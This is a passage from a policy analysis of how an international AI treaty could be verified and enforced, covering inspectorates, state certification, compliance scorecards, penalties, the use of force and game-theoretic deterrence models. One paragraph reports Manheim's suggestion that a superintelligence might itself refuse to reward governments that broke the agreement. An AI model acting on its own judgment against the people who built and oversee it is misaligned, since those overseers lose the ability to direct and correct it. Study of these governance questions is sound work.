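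The percentages are consistent with 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, so a few treaties could account for much of the difference. The database records what negotiators agreed to, not whether inspectors caught violations, so it is good evidence of what states have been willing to accept but weak evidence of what works.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate that would continuously monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another, and a false alarm would lead to a private visit rather than a public charge. The proposal addresses a serious weakness in Scher and colleagues' draft, under which the United States and China must both agree to any challenge inspection and to any finding of a violation, so either could block a case against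 itself. The two governments would have to give up their veto over inspections in advance, and neither has shown any sign of doing so.

Recruiting inspectors would be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. An inspectorate can train people on ordinary salaries to check serial numbers against a register, but it would need the highly paid engineers to decide whether an algorithm counts as forbidden research. This is another reason to base scores on facts where possible.

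*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of firms or AI projects. Governments would agree on minimum standards, each state's regulator would apply them to its own companies, and the organisation would check whether the state's oversight was adequate. Other members could restrict AI trade with states without a certificate. A government without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its firms directly.

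Civil aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' supervision of airlines, not the airlines themselves. In June 2015 it publicly flagged Thailand over failings in how its regulator certified airlines, though this did not mean that every Thai airline was dangerous. It removed the flag in October 2017, after Thailand had rebuilt its system.

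Certifying states would expose fewer company secrets to foreign inspectors and let national regulators act quickly when a firm broke the rules. But Trager and colleagues exclude AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so a government could keep its certificate while its army trained a forbidden model. A national regulator might also protect a company that its government considered vital. Certification is a good measure of whether a state can supervise its industry, but a treaty between rivals would still need inspectors who did not work for the state they were inspecting.

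### What existing AI indices measure

Several organisations publish grades and rankings for AI, but none measures compliance with a treaty. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades companies on their safety practices. Its July 2025 report assessed seven companies, and the highest overall grade was a C+. These grades could help a regulator decide which company to inspect first, but they do not show whether a state has a regulator that does its job.

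Other indices compare countries' capacity. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool uses measures such as research papers, patents and private investment, and the Global AI Index from the British media company Tortoise ranks countries on investment, innovation and implementation. Under a treaty that limited frontier training, a high ranking could reflect poor compliance, because building a huge undeclared cluster would make a state more capable and less compliant.

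The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer. Its first edition, in 2024, examined what 138 countries were doing to protect human rights in the use of AI. It covers laws and government action, but its standards come from the researchers and from broad human rights principles, not from limits that states accepted. No training cap exists, so its compilers could not find a state in breach of one.

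### A sample scorecard

A treaty's rating body could separate the core prohibitions from the reporting duties and give each a different kind of result. The scorecard below is for an imaginary state with the 60 missing chips from the earlier example.

| Obligation | Evidence for the year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Core prohibitions** | | |
| No training run above the limit | Logs from all 14 declared sites | Kept at declared sites |
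| No undeclared cluster above 16 H100s | 60 chips missing | Too little evidence |
| Access for inspectors | 5 of 5 requests granted within 24 hours | Kept |
| No banned research | Interviews and auditors' reports | Written opinion, no grade |
| **Reporting duties** | | |
| Chip register updated on time | 3 of 4 updates | 75 |
| Chip transfers notified 14 days ahead | 46 of 50 transfers | 92 |
| Runs above 10^22 FLOP declared before they began | 19 of 20 known runs | 95 |
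| Incidents reported before outsiders revealed them | 7 of 10 incidents | 70 |
| Average for reporting duties, equal weights | | 83 |

The inspectorate's staff could calculate the figures for reporting duties and leave any finding on a core prohibition to the treaty body, which would ignore the average score of 83. Sixty H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over six months, so inspectors would have about that long to find the missing chips. If they found the chips unused in a warehouse and saw no other sign of an undeclared cluster, the finding on the core prohibition would change to "kept" and the average would stay at 83.

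## Choosing penalties for an AI treaty

Researchers have worked out in much more detail how to detect an undeclared AI cluster than how to respond to one. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but leave the response open. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist and falls back on severe economic sanctions as the baseline.

### The options

The fullest list of penalties is in Scher and colleagues' draft and the earlier version published with *If Anyone Builds It*, which use the same article numbers. Trager and colleagues add import bans to their proposal for certifying states. The table also includes two penalties that neither draft directly provides for: the automatic return of sanctions and the resumption of AI development by other states.

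| Penalty | Who could apply it | Whom it would hurt most | Speed | Text in the drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of votes or shared benefits | The treaty's council or conference | States that rely on other members' computing | Days | Article XI lists extra monitoring and limits on AI activities, but not loss of votes |
| Denial of chips and cloud access | States whose firms make chips or run data centres | States that import or rent their computing | Cloud: a day. Chips: months or years | Article VI of the book's version presumes refusal of chip sales to non-members; Article XI lets the council make a violator give up hardware |
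| Import bans | Each importing government | Exporters of AI products | Weeks, if the law already exists | The certification proposal could make such bans a condition of a state's own certificate |
| Automatic return of sanctions | Governments that had lifted them | States with a previous breach | 30 days in Iran's case | Article XI only lets the council "call for sanctions" |
| Resumption of development | Other AI powers | The violator, but also everyone else | Three months' notice, or less if urgent, plus the time to restart | Withdrawal takes 12 months' notice (Article XV) |
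| Force | Any state with the means | The target and its neighbours | Hours or days | Article XII permits it as a last resort |

Taking away votes would achieve little, because in Scher and colleagues' draft only the United States and China sit on the council at first, and most members have no vote there to lose. Taking away shared computing would be a harsher penalty. MIRI, the institute behind both drafts, suggests giving members access to the coalition's clusters for socially beneficial uses. Losing that access would harm a poor country within days if its hospitals ran their software on those clusters, but it would barely affect a country with large clusters of its own.

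A ban on chip sales works slowly against a state that already has enough chips. If a government needs 10,000 for a training run and owns 12,000, the ban has no effect on that run until more than 2,000 wear out. Scher and colleagues suggest some faster methods for discouraging withdrawal, though they leave them out of their draft treaty. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or fit new chips with locks that disable them unless several governments keep renewing a licence. They could also keep important clusters in third countries, which could seize them. A kill switch might act within minutes, but it would be a tempting target for hackers, and few governments would run anything vital on chips that a rival could destroy.

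Sanctions are often weak because each government would rather leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues' import bans address this problem. Under their strictest option, a state must write the bans into its own law to keep its certificate, so the penalties apply unless governments act together to stop them. The bans would be hard to enforce at the border because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. MIRI's proposed ban on AI services from non-members would be easier to police.

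Writing penalties into national law in advance also makes it possible to punish a first offence, which a snapback cannot do.

The other members could respond to a breach by resuming their own development. The drafts do not list this as a penalty, but Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets members suspend a treaty in some cases after another member's material breach. They must normally give at least three months' notice, though Article 65 allows less in cases of special urgency. Resumption would probably worry the United States and China more than any other penalty, but it would also increase the danger the treaty was meant to reduce.

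### Whether to include force

Article XII of the two drafts lets members take "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, on credible evidence that it is building or about to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. Such actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A state that uses force must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate.

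Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider such actions whether or not the treaty mentioned them, so an explicit rule makes the threat clearer and harder to abuse. They also want a deterrent for governments that wrongly believe superintelligence would benefit them. Such a government might accept any loss of trade to gain the benefits it expected.

The draft calls for sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council before force only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A training run that lasts a few weeks will nearly always count as time-sensitive, so these safeguards would rarely apply to one. The legal basis for force is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, but training a model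 is not an imminent attack. Members could not solve this by agreement, because the Charter prevails over other treaties and non-members would not have consented.

A threat of force also gives states a reason to hide what they have, as the strikes on Iran did. If a government feared air strikes, filing its chip register would mean handing over a list of targets.

Between great powers, threatening sabotage could start the conflict it was meant to prevent. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each power threatens to sabotage the others' AI projects to deter them from seeking dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the idea compelling but rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other over AI. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.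 *Against racing to AGI* says it is unclear whether deterrence would reduce or increase the risk from AI that doesn't act as its developers intended.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the research organisation RAND, models the United States and China as players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation gives both the highest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both do. This model leaves out the future dealings that help hold treaties together, which later models in the paper add. Still, the result suggests that the two governments could be tempted to sabotage each other even if a treaty did not authorise it.

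On balance, the case for leaving force out of the treaty is stronger. A clause authorizing force would add little to what the United States or China could already threaten, and it would discourage weaker states from making honest declarations. A treaty could instead protect the sites that states declare. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992.

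### When a penalty deters

The inequality g ≤ p × L comes from comparing two payoffs. If complying is worth zero, cheating is worth g − pL on average. Cheating does not pay if this is zero or less:

pL ≥ g, or p ≥ g ÷ L

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 30, the chance of detection must be at least 1/3.

This assumes that the penalty arrives in time to matter. A state that has already finished a decisive model might no longer care about losing trade. Let q be the chance that the penalty lands before the gain becomes irreversible, and suppose that a late penalty costs the state nothing:

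p × q × L ≥ g

If q is 50%, p must be at least 2/3. If q is 25%, p would have to be at least 4/3, which is impossible. Even certain detection would then not deter the state unless the loss rose to at least 40.

The assumption that a late penalty has no effect on the state is pessimistic. If the state still lost 10 units from a late penalty, its average loss after detection would be 20 units when q is 50%, and p would need to reach only 1/2. A penalty that still hurts the state after the model exists can therefore partly make up for slow enforcement.

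### Punishment as advanced AI approaches

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, published in 2026 by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, uses game theory to study two rival states racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the first stage, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry beyond what its domestic policy requires. In the second, which repeats until AGI arrives, each state complies, races openly or cheats in secret. Neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

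Sytsma and Moon find that restraint depends on the choice made in the first stage. A government that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying. Restraint can fail even when both states want it, if one doubts that the other will make its industry visible. The state that finds transparency more burdensome limits what the two can agree on, so its rival may gain by paying for some of that state's monitoring equipment.

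Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating without any penalty. Suppose a secret training run would bring a state 10 units but add 5 percentage points to the risk of a disaster in which the state would lose 100. The added risk reduces the run's expected value to 5. If the state would lose 30 when caught, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Fear of catastrophe does not deter a government that thinks its run is safe. Sytsma and Moon conclude that detection is still necessary to deter states that cheat mainly to reach AGI first.

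Punishment weakens as AGI approaches because less time remains to impose it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state gains 30 by cheating, has a 50% chance of being caught and, if caught, loses 5 a month until AGI arrives.

| Months left after detection | Total loss if caught | Average loss | Does cheating pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 120 | 60 | No |
| 12 | 60 | 30 | Break-even |
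| 6 | 30 | 15 | Yes |

A burst of good test results could undermine a treaty by convincing states that AGI is close, even if it were ten years away.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the end of the race. Good verification can remove the pressure to take risks while both sides are far from AGI, but a state that is behind and can see its rival has almost finished may deploy an unsafe system early to avoid losing everything. The paper recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. If the prize is worth 100, a 60–40 split makes winning worth 20 more than losing, instead of 100 more when the winner takes everything.

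RAND likewise recommends rules that link what a state receives after AGI to how it behaved before, and advises governments to create them while ordinary punishment can still enforce them. But a state with a decisive lead would have to honour the bargain when nobody could force it to. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that if governments and the public clearly condemned cheating in advance, a well-intentioned superintelligence would know of the agreement and might itself refuse to reward those who had broken it to build the system. A cheating government could try to train its system to be loyal only to that government, but Manheim argues that such a system would be untrustworthy and therefore disastrous for its makers. A government reckless enough to cheat may not believe this, so the proposal could support other penalties but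 could not replace them.

### Resumed development as the penalty

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the only punishment is that the other side resumes development. A leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI models. Each receives a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it advances in secret and succeeds, and 1.0 if both race. A country that keeps the pause while the other advances receives 0.6.

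A government that cheats therefore gains 0.7 over complying if it succeeds. If the other side catches it in time and restarts, it ends up 2.2 worse off than if it had succeeded. To make cheating unprofitable on average, the chance of timely detection must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. At 32%, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

Monitoring becomes more expensive as the pause continues. Gan assumes that the world's computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later can use more of it. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspectors would have to work faster to keep the same chance of catching a secret programme in time, and eventually the inspections would cost more than the countries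 gain from the pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would still pay for enough monitoring |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month after detection | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months after detection | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

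The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The effect of delay is more reliable, because a country that needs two months to restart has two months less to detect the breach. Some technical safeguards could lengthen that delay. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements in which chips enforce the rules. If one side has secretly learned to bypass the restrictions, the other may need extra time to remove them from its own chips while the cheat's lead grows.

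The threat to resume must also be believable. In the example, the victim of cheating would restart because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Gan also tries a scenario in which an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The victim would then rather wait, so the threat would not deter cheating until about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly. The threat is therefore least believable when a race would be most dangerous, which is a problem for anyone relying on resumption.

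### Penalties that keep states from joining

A heavy penalty deters cheating, but it can also deter joining, because inspectors sometimes accuse an innocent state. Let p₀ be the chance that a compliant member suffers the penalty by mistake, and let b be what it gains from membership after paying the costs of compliance. A member stays honest if

(p − p₀) × L ≥ g

and an honest state joins if

b ≥ p₀ × L

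The penalty must therefore be at least g ÷ (p − p₀) to prevent cheating and at most b ÷ p₀ to attract members. If g is 10, b is 2, p is 50% and p₀ is 5%, the penalty must be between about 22 and 40 units. If the error rate p₀ doubles to 10%, the penalty must be at least 25 and at most 20, so no penalty meets both conditions.

Better inspections help with both problems because they catch more cheats and lead to fewer false accusations. The members can also make staying outside less attractive. If import bans and chip denial lower a non-member's payoff by 3 units, an honest state will join as long as p₀ × L is at most 5. Any L between 25 and 50 would then work, even with the higher error rate.

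This is the strongest argument for MIRI's combination of shared computing for members and restrictions for everyone else. The combination works best on a middle-sized state that needs both foreign chips and foreign customers. It would do much less to persuade the United States or China to join, and without them the restrictions would have little effect.

### How long past penalties took

The cases of Greece, Syria and Iran show how long a penalty can take under existing treaties. The last column illustrates how far AI might progress while a treaty body waited to act on a finding. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of task AI models can complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. The comparison is only illustrative, because the trend may not continue and a working AI treaty would be meant to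 stop it.

| Case | From breach to penalty | From finding to penalty | Growth in AI task length over the second delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece: loss of emissions trading, April 2008 | At most 15½ months | None | None |
| Syria: loss of vote, April 2021 | 49 months | 12½ months | 8-fold |
| Iran: first UN sanctions, December 2006 | About 15 years | 15 months | 12-fold |
| Iran: return of UN sanctions, September 2025 | 75 months | 30 days | 1.2-fold |

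The starting dates involve some judgement. Greece's delay runs from 1 January 2007, the Kyoto Protocol's deadline for its national system to be ready. Syria's runs from the first sarin attack on Ltamenah, and the "finding" is the investigators' report. Iran's first case runs from 1991, when it imported uranium without declaring it. Its second runs from July 2019, when it began to exceed the limits of the 2015 deal. The 30 days run from the European notice that started the snapback.

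Penalties followed findings most quickly where the parties had agreed on the penalty in advance. Greece lost its trading rights in the same decision that found it non-compliant, and the snapback of sanctions on Iran followed a fixed timetable. Where governments had to negotiate after the finding, they took a year or more. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^24 FLOP at the time of a finding would need about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP 15 months later.

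Detection took longer than punishment in most of these cases, and a pre-arranged penalty doesn't speed up detection. The Europeans also waited years after learning of Iran's excess enrichment before they used the snapback, because they still hoped for a negotiated settlement.

### A sequence of responses

Both drafts require a state to acknowledge another member's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Article XI sets no deadline for the council to find a violation or choose a penalty. The sequence below keeps the drafts' deadlines for replies and access, and adds later steps based on the Greek case and the snapback.

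| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Decision rule | Penalty for missing the deadline | Cure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Private question | Unexplained power use or missing chips | 5 days to explain | Inspectorate staff decide | None | An explanation that the records support |
| 2. Inspection | No adequate explanation | 24 hours to open the site | Head of the inspectorate decides | Inspectorate names the state and publishes the refusal | Full access |
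| 3. Shutdown | Inspectors find an undeclared cluster, or the state refuses access | 3 days to switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm it | Automatic | Members stop chip sales and close cloud accounts | Chips switched off, sealed and registered |
| 4. Trade penalties | No confirmed shutdown | 5 more days | Penalties start unless two-thirds of the council vote to stop them; the accused has no vote | Import bans and asset freezes under laws already in force | Confirmed shutdown and surrender of the model |
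| 5. Referral | No cure 30 days after step 4 | Set by the Security Council | Majority of the council | Wider sanctions, if the Security Council agrees | As in step 4, with sanctions lifted in stages |

Suppose a middle-sized state hosts an undeclared data centre with 1,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, the chips would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. On day 10 the inspectorate notices that a disused warehouse draws far more power than its owner reports, and privately asks the government about it. On day 15 the government says the site mines cryptocurrency but provides no records. The head of the inspectorate orders an inspection, and the state has until day 16 to open the site.

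If the government lets the inspectors in, they find that the run has used about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still below the 10^24 limit. The state has failed to register the cluster or get approval for the run. The operator switches off the chips by day 19, and the inspectors seal them and take custody of the unfinished model. The state faces no trade penalty. Its annual rating records the missing registration and how quickly the government corrected it.

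If the government refuses access, the inspectorate publishes the refusal on day 16. Chip sales and cloud access stop on day 19, and the trade penalties begin on day 24, five days before the run reaches the limit. If the government gives in at that point, it has gained only an unfinished model, which it must surrender. If it still refuses, the run passes the limit on day 29, and the referral to the Security Council on day 54 comes too late to prevent this.

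The state's friends could not easily protect it, because on a fifteen-member council that included the accused, ten of the other fourteen members would have to vote to stop the trade penalties. Mistaken penalties are also less likely than under a system that acts on suspicion, because every penalty follows something inspectors have seen themselves, such as a locked gate or a running cluster. That keeps p₀ low, so the members can set heavier penalties without driving honest states away.

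Trade penalties could still come too late. They begin 14 days after the first sign of trouble, so they arrive before the run reaches the limit only if that sign appears in the first 15 days. If it is equally likely to appear on any day of the run, q is about 52%. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the chance of noticing the run must then be about 64%. If the members shortened the whole sequence to a week, q would rise to 76% and the required chance would fall to 44%. But a week may be too short for an innocent government to find out what a private company is doing.

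If the accused state were the United States or China, it could veto the wider sanctions in step 5. It could not block the earlier steps on its own, but the other members would have to cut trade with one of the world's two largest economies, and many would probably look for a reason not to. This kind of sequence also cannot stop a run on a much larger cluster in time. With 10,000 H100s, the run would take about three days and finish before the state's answer to the first question was due, so the inspectorate would have to find the chips before anyone switched them on.
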